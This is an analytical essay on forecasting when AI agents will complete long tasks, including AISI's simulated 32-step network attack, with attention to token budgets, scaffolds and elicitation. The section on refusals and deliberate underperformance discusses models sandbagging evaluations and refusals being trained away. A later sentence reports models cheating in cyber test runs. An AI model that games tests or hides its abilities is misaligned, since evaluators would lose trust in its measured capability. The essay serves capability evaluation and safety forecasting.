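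Erdil proposes reasoning from how hard a task is for any system to learn. The human brain can learn these tasks, so its resources should be enough. He estimates that developers already have as much computing power and, for most tasks, as much training data as a person uses, but lack an equally efficient learning algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most about 10^45 calculations. AI developers have used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 so far, and Erdil expects that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the required amount is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range up to 10^45, that growth covers about three of the remaining 15 to 19 ranges. He rounds this to a 20% chance of finding a good enough algorithm by 2030, then halves it to 10% to allow for errors in his model.

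That calculation is much too rough to date a particular attack, and it assumes that evolution is a guide to how hard the same search will be for researchers. But Erdil's distinction is useful for interpreting partial results. If agents pass each step at least some of the time, an evaluator can extend the trend in each step's success rate, but a step that no agent has ever passed, such as step 20, has no trend to extend. Erdil expects such gaps to make forecasts too late because new abilities can appear suddenly, though they could also make a forecast too early if the missing ability is harder to acquire than the earlier ones.

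### Reasons to expect faster or slower growth

Kwa and colleagues expect that better training for agents, and eventually automating AI research, would speed up the trend. METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic found some evidence that the speed-up has begun. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

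Infobae reports that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks with easily checked answers, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion.

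Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how she forecast too low by relying on the long trend. In January 2026 she calculated that the trend implied a 50% time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have accelerated. Within two months, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. She did not take METR's exact figure literally, but she considered her forecast much too conservative.

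The doubling time need not stay constant. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings will take 26 months instead of 40. If each takes 10% longer, ten will take 64 months. Changes this small are barely detectable in past data, but they greatly affect long forecasts. According to METR's limitations note, changing a similar setting in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, can move its date for the first AI able to automate coding between 2028 and 2050.

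Growth could also slow if developers can't keep increasing training compute at the same rate, although Kwa and colleagues expect better algorithms to make up part of the difference. Recent training methods may also work mainly on problems whose answers a computer can check. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

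In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI has made much less progress on real work inside AI companies than the benchmark trends predict. He points out that the length of research tasks OpenAI's agents could do with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied.

OpenAI's own figures support him on the level of ability, but less clearly on the growth rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Even in October, the agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which puts them far below the 12-hour horizon METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 in February. But they did better on the longer tasks in October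 than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

Even that comparison is uncertain. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* notes that OpenAI's staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. The figures understate the agents' progress if staff handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if staff learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those.

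## Choosing the token budget and the elicitation effort

Every point on a trend line comes from runs that the token budget could have ended early. If the evaluator sets the budget too low, an agent that could have finished the task with more tokens appears unable to do it.

Suppose an agent attempts a 32-step attack five times with a cap of 10 million tokens, and each step takes slightly less than a million. All five runs complete ten steps and hit the cap during the eleventh. An evaluator who scores the eleventh step as failed counts 50 passes and 5 failures, which gives a step success rate of 0.91 and a 5% chance (0.91^32) of completing the attack. But the agent never failed a step, and 50 passes without a failure are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any step success rate above 0.94. If the later steps are no harder than the first ten, the chance of completing the attack could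 be anywhere from 15% to 100%. When a run hits the cap, the evaluator should count the completed steps as passes and leave the unfinished step out of the calculation.

Agents also use up a budget faster than its size suggests, because evaluators often count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. An agent usually rereads its history before each action, so once that history reaches 100,000 tokens, a budget of 2.5 million allows only about 25 more actions. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which ran four commercial agents for up to 100 million tokens per task, counts this reread text even when the provider has stored it. Other tests may not, so evaluators should say what their budget includes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) checked 61 published sources on five common tests and found that 42 gave no token limit at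 all.

Comparisons with people can have the same fault. On PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning papers, researchers with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent. But joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the researchers had four times as long.

### Why the longest tasks are cut off first

In July 2026, AISI published a study of test-time compute, the computing an agent uses while it works on a task. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. The tokens rose with human time according to a power law:

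fewest tokens ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts agents off on long tasks but not on short ones. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model finished "The Last Ones", a 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

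Individual tasks can be far from this trend. According to AISI, Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the six cyber tasks of eight hours or more while using at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The network attack is at most two and a half times as long as those tasks but needed at least twelve times the budget, so human time is only a rough guide to the tokens a particular attack needs. The data also exclude tasks that no agent has solved, some of which may need the most tokens. *Think Fast* (2026), which measured tokens differently, found a steeper relationship, in which tasks that took humans ten times as long used about 15 times as many reasoning tokens.

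Token use can rise because developers spend more on the same work or because the tasks are larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these two causes and argues that most recent progress probably does not depend on unsustainable spending. If the tokens needed per hour of human work stay the same or fall as tasks get longer (k is at most 1), a forecaster has no reason to expect long tasks to become too expensive just because of their length.

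### How the budget changes the horizon and its trend

Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% time horizon of the best models on AISI's cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months. A forecaster who compared an old result at the low cap with a new one at the high cap would mistake the effect of the larger budget for about a year of progress.

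The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one because it comes from extending a fitted curve past AISI's longest task, which takes 12 hours. The power law implies that twenty times the tokens should be enough for tasks at least twenty times as long. But the horizon grew only sevenfold, so agents presumably failed many long tasks for reasons other than the token budget.

The budget also affects the apparent rate of progress. For models released in the year before the study, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. For example, a year-old model might have a horizon of 30 minutes at the low budget and 90 minutes at the high one, while the newest model has a horizon of 2 hours at the low budget and 14 hours at the high one. The horizon would then have doubled twice in the year at the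 low budget (every six months) and 3.2 times at the high one (every 3.7 months). The two trends would have the same slope if the larger budget multiplied both models' horizons by the same factor.

AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for the horizon can't be divided by 1.6 to get a doubling time of 2.9 months at 50 million tokens, because the two figures cover different periods. The 4.7 months describes models from late 2024 to February 2026, and the 60% applies to models from the year before July 2026. The calculation needs the doubling time of those more recent models at 2.5 million tokens. If that were six months, the doubling time at 50 million would be 3.75 months, and if it were four months, the doubling time at 50 million would be 2.5 months.

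McFadyen and colleagues found that, with larger budgets, newer models solve more tasks, especially hard ones, and solve them more reliably, but don't consistently use fewer tokens per task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test, so an evaluator interested in one attack can't assume that results for that attack will follow the average.

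### Testing whether a curve has levelled off

If more tokens no longer help, the cap is not hiding anything that the same setup could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five tests:

| Test | Usual budget (upper end) | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
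| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. But on HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. AISI suggests that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a similar split within cybersecurity. Larger budgets helped agents solve more hacking puzzles but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of investigating attacks as a defender.

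To check whether a curve is still rising at the cap B, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score there with the score at half the budget:

remaining slope = (score at B − score at B/2) / log10(2)

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If an agent scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, the slope is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. The researchers treat anything below 1 point as weak growth, so this curve has not levelled off. By the same standard, all ten models tested on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

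This test needs many runs. A slope of 1 point means only 0.3% of runs succeed in the second half of the budget. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes are enough to classify the curve as still rising. An evaluator who makes ten runs of one attack would almost certainly miss a rise this small. Even if none of the ten succeeds that late, the true chance of a late success could be as high as 26%.

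The evaluator should also check why the failed runs ended. On TerminalBench, more than a third of them had used up their tokens. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer and the scaffold stopped it. When runs end this way, a flat curve shows that this setup had stopped producing new answers, and a different setup might still do better.

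*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the average success rate. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens, but it may not continue. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined.

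A smooth average can also hide sudden changes on single tasks. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) found that the successful runs of a given task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. The success rate on that task therefore rises over a fairly narrow range of budgets, and the average rises steadily because the range differs from task to task. An agent might never complete an attack with 10 million tokens but often complete it with 30 million. If the agent is still completing new steps when it reaches the cap, the evaluator has a good reason to try a larger budget.

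Shorter runs may eventually replace some of these long ones. Jorgensen and colleagues told successive model generations apart using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is usually what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities wants to know.

### Scaffolds, prompts and training

A better scaffold can make a large difference, but a more elaborate one isn't always better. METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their models. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with its company's tool than with METR's scaffolds, one of which is very simple.

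Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compares 180 agent configurations, including teams of agents. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent on tasks that could be split into parallel parts, such as financial reasoning. On sequential reasoning, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. Many attacks have steps that must happen in order, so an evaluator who tests only teams might badly underestimate what one agent can do.

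Dividing a budget among separate attempts has similarly mixed effects. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any succeeded. The short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

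Small changes to the instructions also matter. Some agents submit an answer without checking it, even with plenty of budget left. METR recommends fixing this with training or a scaffold that reminds the agent to check its answer and shows how many tokens remain. *When Agents Slow Down* restarts the same session whenever an agent stops before using up its budget. McFadyen and colleagues let models revise their answers and try again. From the first answer to the best one, scores rose by an average of 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

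Evaluators can also train the model for the kind of task in the test. METR's 2024 guidelines separate failures that a little training would fix, such as badly formatted commands, from a real lack of skill, such as misunderstanding a technical concept. Under the guidelines, evaluators should correct the first kind of failure wherever it appears. They can try to correct the second kind on practice tasks, but must not correct any that remain in the final test. METR described this division as an informed guess that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

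### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A model may be able to complete a task but refuse to. Suppose it refuses in 12 of 20 runs and completes the task in 2 of the other 8. Its success rate is 10% across all runs and 25% across the runs it attempted. Someone who has stolen the model, or downloaded one with public weights, can probably remove the refusals with a little training, so the 25% is more relevant to them. The 10% is closer to what a member of the public would get from a single request, although rewording the request might help. Evaluators should report both rates and say whether safeguards were active, as AISI did for its hardened-network tests.

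Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect because the model appears to try. A developer might have trained it to fail certain tests, or it might have learned in training to hide an ability. More tokens would not help, so underperformance could keep its curve flat at every budget. METR suggests testing the evaluation on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can recover its full performance without the password, their methods work against that kind of concealment, but they might not work against others.

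Success rates normally fall as tasks get harder, and METR treats a low success rate on easy tasks as a sign that something is wrong with the elicitation. An evaluator can't tell from this pattern whether the model failed on purpose, had a faulty tool, or was just weak at those tasks, but can use it to decide which failures to investigate.

### When elicitation overstates the risk

An evaluator who works hard to get the best result from a model can end up measuring what the two achieve together. In the earlier six-step example, only one run in 20 finished, because agents rarely passed step 4. If a hint in the prompt raised the success rate at that step from 11% to 90%, about 40% of runs would finish. That figure would be a fair estimate for an expert who can supply the hint, but far too high for a user who can't.

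Feedback can act as a hint too. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised scores by 25 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and by 9 points when it didn't. An attacker often gets this feedback from the attack itself, because an exploit either opens the server or doesn't. Someone designing a biological experiment usually has to wait for the laboratory result. McFadyen and colleagues also credited each run with its best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests.

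Choosing the setup that scores best out of many inflates the measured completion rate, because the top score is partly luck. If ten scaffolds all have a true completion probability of 30% and the evaluator runs each ten times, the best will complete about 53% of its runs on average. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing a scaffold on practice tasks, then measuring it with new runs on the real ones.

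Models can also get high scores by breaking the rules. AISI found cheating in about 8–14% of cyber test runs by five leading models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Whether a budget is unrealistic depends on who might use the model. In AISI's study with Irregular, a run with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which most individuals could afford. Irregular proposes measuring the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Imagine an attack with these results at three budgets:

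| Average cost per run | Completion probability | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1% | $200 |
| $10 | 20% | $50 |
| $40 | 25% | $160 |

AISI suggests estimating capability at the budget with the lowest cost per success, here $10 a run, to avoid overspending. That is sensible for predicting what a cost-conscious attacker would do, but it leaves out the 25% success rate available to an attacker who has only one attempt and is willing to pay for a larger budget.

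### Keeping one setup stable and making another as strong as possible

An evaluator who improves the scaffold and raises the budget with every new model can't tell how much of the progress came from the model. To keep results comparable over time, AISI holds its narrow cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens with a simple scaffold, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. The low cap also keeps AISI's tasks hard enough to measure the models' horizons properly, because without it the models succeed too often.

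But a stable cap can still give an inaccurate trend, because it holds back the newest models most. A low-budget trend mainly shows what models can do with few tokens. For a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release today, it is more useful to test the model with the strongest setup that a plausible attacker could build. Forecasts also need to distinguish between low and high elicitation, and Pimpale and colleagues made a separate forecast for each.

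Evaluators can get both kinds of result from the same runs if they record how many tokens each step took. They run every model with the largest budget they can afford, then calculate what it would have completed under any smaller cap. *Beyond Success Rate* uses this method to compare budgets without repeating the runs. METR points out that an agent may work differently if it is told its token limit, just as a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's. Cutting off a long run at 2.5 million tokens may therefore understate what the agent would have done if told about that limit at the start.

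A change of scaffold can't be undone in the same way, so the evaluator needs to run at least one older model on both scaffolds. Suppose the old model completes 4 steps with the old scaffold and 7 with the new one, and the new model completes 10 with the new scaffold. Without the extra test, the evaluator would credit the new model with the whole rise from 4 steps to 10, when half of it came from the scaffold.

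## How forecasts from partial results have fared

"The Last Ones", the AI Security Institute's (AISI) 32-step simulated attack on an undefended company network, is the clearest published test of these methods because AISI reported how far agents got both before and after one of them finished. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 runs. In May, AISI added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens.

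### Trend lines through the average

A straight line through the averages of 16 steps in February and 22 in April rises by three steps a month and reaches 32 in mid-July. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 32 doesn't reach 31 until the end of October. Both methods estimate when nearly every run will finish. Using either one in April to forecast the first success would have given a date three months or more too late, because the first runs had already finished that month.

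Mythos Preview's average is a poor guide here because three of its ten runs dominate it. Those three finished, and they account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps the model completed. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. So about four-fifths of the rise from 16 to 22 came from the three finished runs.

Ten runs also leave the slope very uncertain. The gap between the three finished runs and the other seven alone gives the average of 22 a standard error of at least two steps. The straight line reaches 32 in October if Mythos Preview's true average was 20, and in June if it was 24.

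### The constant step-success formula

The formula that assumes the same success rate at every step converts each average into a chance of finishing:

| Model | Average steps | Predicted chance of finishing | Runs finished | Chances compatible with the runs (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

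Neither result rules out its prediction. With a 22% chance of finishing, ten runs would all fail about 9% of the time, and with a 46% chance, three or fewer would succeed about a quarter of the time. But the formula was too high in both cases. It predicts about seven finished runs out of the combined 20, and a total of three or fewer would occur only about 5% of the time. (That figure is rough, because the predictions come from the same runs.)

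The unfinished runs suggest why. At these step success rates, failed runs should average about 12 steps for Opus 4.6 and 13 or 14 for Mythos Preview, but they averaged about 16 and 18. The agents were apparently more reliable early in the attack than the formula assumes, and less reliable later. The later steps may be harder, or the token limit may have stopped runs that were still making progress. AISI found that Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens. More tokens would raise the completion probability if the limit was the problem, but would help much less if the later steps are harder.

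Despite its errors, the formula would have given a better warning than the trend lines. In February it implied a 91% chance that at least one of ten runs by Opus 4.6 would finish. That was about two months too early, but for someone preparing defences, this is a much less serious mistake than being three months late.

The rise from 3 finished runs to 6 between the two versions of Mythos Preview is weak evidence of progress, because a difference of at least three would occur about a quarter of the time even if both versions were equally capable. The dates of the two posts also don't show how long the improvement took. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Anthropic's partners received the newer version, whereas AISI had tested the earlier one before deployment. Plotting the two results a month apart would therefore give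 far too steep a trend.

### A shorter attack that was harder

AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as seven steps long. The April version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Using the per-step success rate from the 32-step attack on the company network to forecast the seven-step attack on the industrial one would have badly overstated the risk. The formula gives the April version a rate of 0.976 per step on the company network. At that rate it would finish seven steps 84% of the time, but it never completed the industrial attack. The newer version's results imply a rate of 0.984 on the company network and 0.84 on the industrial one, so it failed ten times as often per step on the industrial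 attack. A step in the industrial test is evidently much larger than a step in the company test.

In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, so AISI cautioned that its failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. Starting the agent beyond those sections, as in the milestone method, would have tested the industrial part directly. Without such a test, the fact that no model had completed the industrial attack by April was little help in forecasting when one would.

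Forecasts from early steps can also be too high. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, with older closed models. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6. On the 32-step attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, getting about as far overall as the older Opus 4.5. A forecast from the first 11 steps would have put GLM-5.2 about three months further ahead than it was. AISI notes that the step counts alone are not enough to tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain such a long attack.

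### Forecasts of benchmark scores

The AISI case covers only two attacks. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts more systematically, using the percentage of tasks that models finish on standard benchmarks instead of the steps they finish within one task. They compared six ways of predicting the best models' scores. Two fit an S-shaped curve directly to scores, using either release date or training compute. The other four used one of those inputs to predict a general measure of ability, then used that measure to predict the benchmark score. The measure was either a combined score from several tests or an Elo rating, which reflects how often people prefer one model's answers to another's.

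The researchers tested the methods on past data by sorting 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. The best method predicted a combined score from the release date, then the benchmark score from the combined score, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 8.2 percentage points. Using Elo instead of the combined score gave an error of 9.5 points, and predicting the benchmark score directly from the release date gave 12.5. The worst method, which started from compute and used Elo as the middle stage, had an error of 19.7 points.

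The errors are small enough for the forecasts to be useful, but the method was tested on an easier problem than the one it was then used for. The test covered six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, none of which required an agent to work through a long task. Some prediction windows were only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence about accuracy over longer periods.

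They then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), Cybench (hacking puzzles from professional competitions) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems). The weak-elicitation forecast used results from a simple scaffold limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and the strong-elicitation forecast added the best publicly reported results. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the simple scaffold scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best public scaffold scored 62.2%.

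Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contains results for checking these forecasts. It reviews an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. The table compares both sets of forecasts with the outcome.

| Benchmark | Best score known at the time of the survey | Survey median for end of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026 (weak / strong elicitation) | Result at end of 2025 |
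|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 54% / 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 55% / 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 / no forecast | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | No forecast | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | No forecast | 40.7% |

The results are the best anyone reported, so they should be compared with the forecasts for strong elicitation. The forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which is within the error seen in the earlier test, and 16 points too low on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that their two Cybench forecasts were close together and suspected that few people had yet tried hard to get good results on that benchmark, which would mean that their "strong" forecast was based on weakly elicited models.

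The RE-Bench forecast was also far below the actual score of 1.13, but this comparison is less fair because the forecast assumed little elicitation and the score covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

For someone preparing safeguards, the errors that matter are in dates, which are hard to compare with errors in percentage points. The researchers expected that, with strong elicitation, scores would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and on Cybench in December 2026. A straight line in log-odds from each January forecast to its 90% date gives a rough way to convert points into months. By this measure, the score at the end of 2025 was about six months ahead of the forecast on Cybench and about three months behind on SWE-bench Verified.

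With the simple scaffold, the forecast date for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was January 2028, almost two years later than with strong elicitation.

The intervals around the dates were wide. For strong elicitation, they ran from October 2025 to September 2027 on SWE-bench Verified and from April 2026 to April 2029 on Cybench. For RE-Bench, the central date for matching the expert baseline was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The reported score passed that baseline about a year before the central date but still inside the interval. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling their data, which shows how much the dates depend on which models were in the sample. This method can't account for a change in how developers train models, and such a change was already under way. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*,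 a summary of the paper, says that some of the researchers thought their own estimates were too conservative because reasoning models were getting better at using extra computing.

### When the benchmark itself fails

The forecast of 90% on SWE-bench Verified has since become hard to judge. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained why scores had stayed near 80%. It cited estimates that 5–10% of the problems contain errors, and its own finding that models had collectively solved 87% of them at least once.

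OpenAI's audit of February 2026 was less reassuring. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 82 (59.4% of those examined, or about 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A score of 90% requires 450 passes, and only 418 problems remain outside those 82, so a model would have to pass at least 32 problems with faulty tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would allow a model to pass a faulty test by reproducing the expected answer.

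A model that solved every sound problem honestly might therefore have scored only about 84%. The forecast of 87% for January 2026 may have been too high partly because the curve assumed a maximum of 100%. Similarly, a broken step in a simulated attack could make a forecast of when a model will complete the attack look too early.

### What panels and individuals expected

Forecasts by people can draw on information that a fitted curve leaves out, but they have often gone wrong in similar ways. The median Cybench forecast in the AI Digest survey was 20 points too low, slightly worse than the curve's. Based on respondents' written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that many didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because of the scrutiny these would attract, so part of the error may come from misjudging what companies would report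 rather than what models could do.

The survey also asked about risk ratings under OpenAI's safety framework. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium during 2025, and a 65% chance of the same change for model autonomy. Both happened. The median was only 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which also happened. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats. According to Epoch AI, they were right about that but overlooked that a model could also be rated high for giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. A single event that was given a 30% chance can't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, but this case does show that forecasters can be right about the hardest step and still underestimate a risk that doesn't depend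 on it.

The following year's forecasts began to look too low sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure for any model by the end of the year. The longest until then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 3 among the general public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

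The record had already passed the public's median forecast. The experts' median could still turn out right, but only if the record rose by no more than about 10% in the rest of the year. At the 4.2-month doubling time AISI calculated from METR's results, a 10% rise takes about 17 days.

Whether or not the panel reasoned this way, its answers match METR's long-run trend. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, a doubling time of 207 days gives 3.5 hours at the end of December, and the faster rate of 4.2 months gives 6 hours. Another part of the problem was that the panel was extrapolating from an older model. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview almost two weeks before the survey opened, but METR had not yet published the model's horizon. The AI Digest survey had a similar fault. Its first respondents saw a best score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, and the organisers replaced it with 71.7% only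 several weeks later.

The panel's longer forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes, which would take under ten months at METR's long-run rate. Experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but 2030 is a sensible median only if the slowdown is severe.

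Ajeya Cotra's record shows that forecasting well one year doesn't guarantee forecasting well the next. She came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she gave a 20% chance that the longest 50% time horizon would exceed 40 hours by the end of the year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised her central guess for that horizon from 24 hours to more than 100.

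Cotra based that reversal on more than METR's estimate of a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. Ten months of growth at the long-run rate would turn 12 hours into about 33, but starting from the ends of METR's confidence interval would give 15 to 183 hours, so the measurement alone would not have ruled out her original median. She also points out that of the 19 software tasks in METR's tests that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She adds that METR may struggle to build tasks long enough to measure a 100-hour horizon, in which case nobody will be able to settle either forecast properly.

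### When progress was slower than forecast

Several prominent forecasts for 2025 were too fast. The best documented is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that made numerical predictions for each stage. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. It was still below 85% at the end of the year.

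The group got 65% by averaging its predictions within each category and then across categories. Averaging all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The result for time horizons depends on which of the group's forecasts is used for comparison. Measured progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from its April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on its published graph, which contained an error.

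Members of the group made the same kind of mistake in the AI Digest survey. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer's worst result relative to other forecasters was on SWE-bench Verified, which he overestimated, and that Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, which they also overestimated. Epoch AI noticed that some respondents had predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its tasks.

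In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A forecaster's general view of AI was therefore not much help in deciding whose predictions for the following year to trust.

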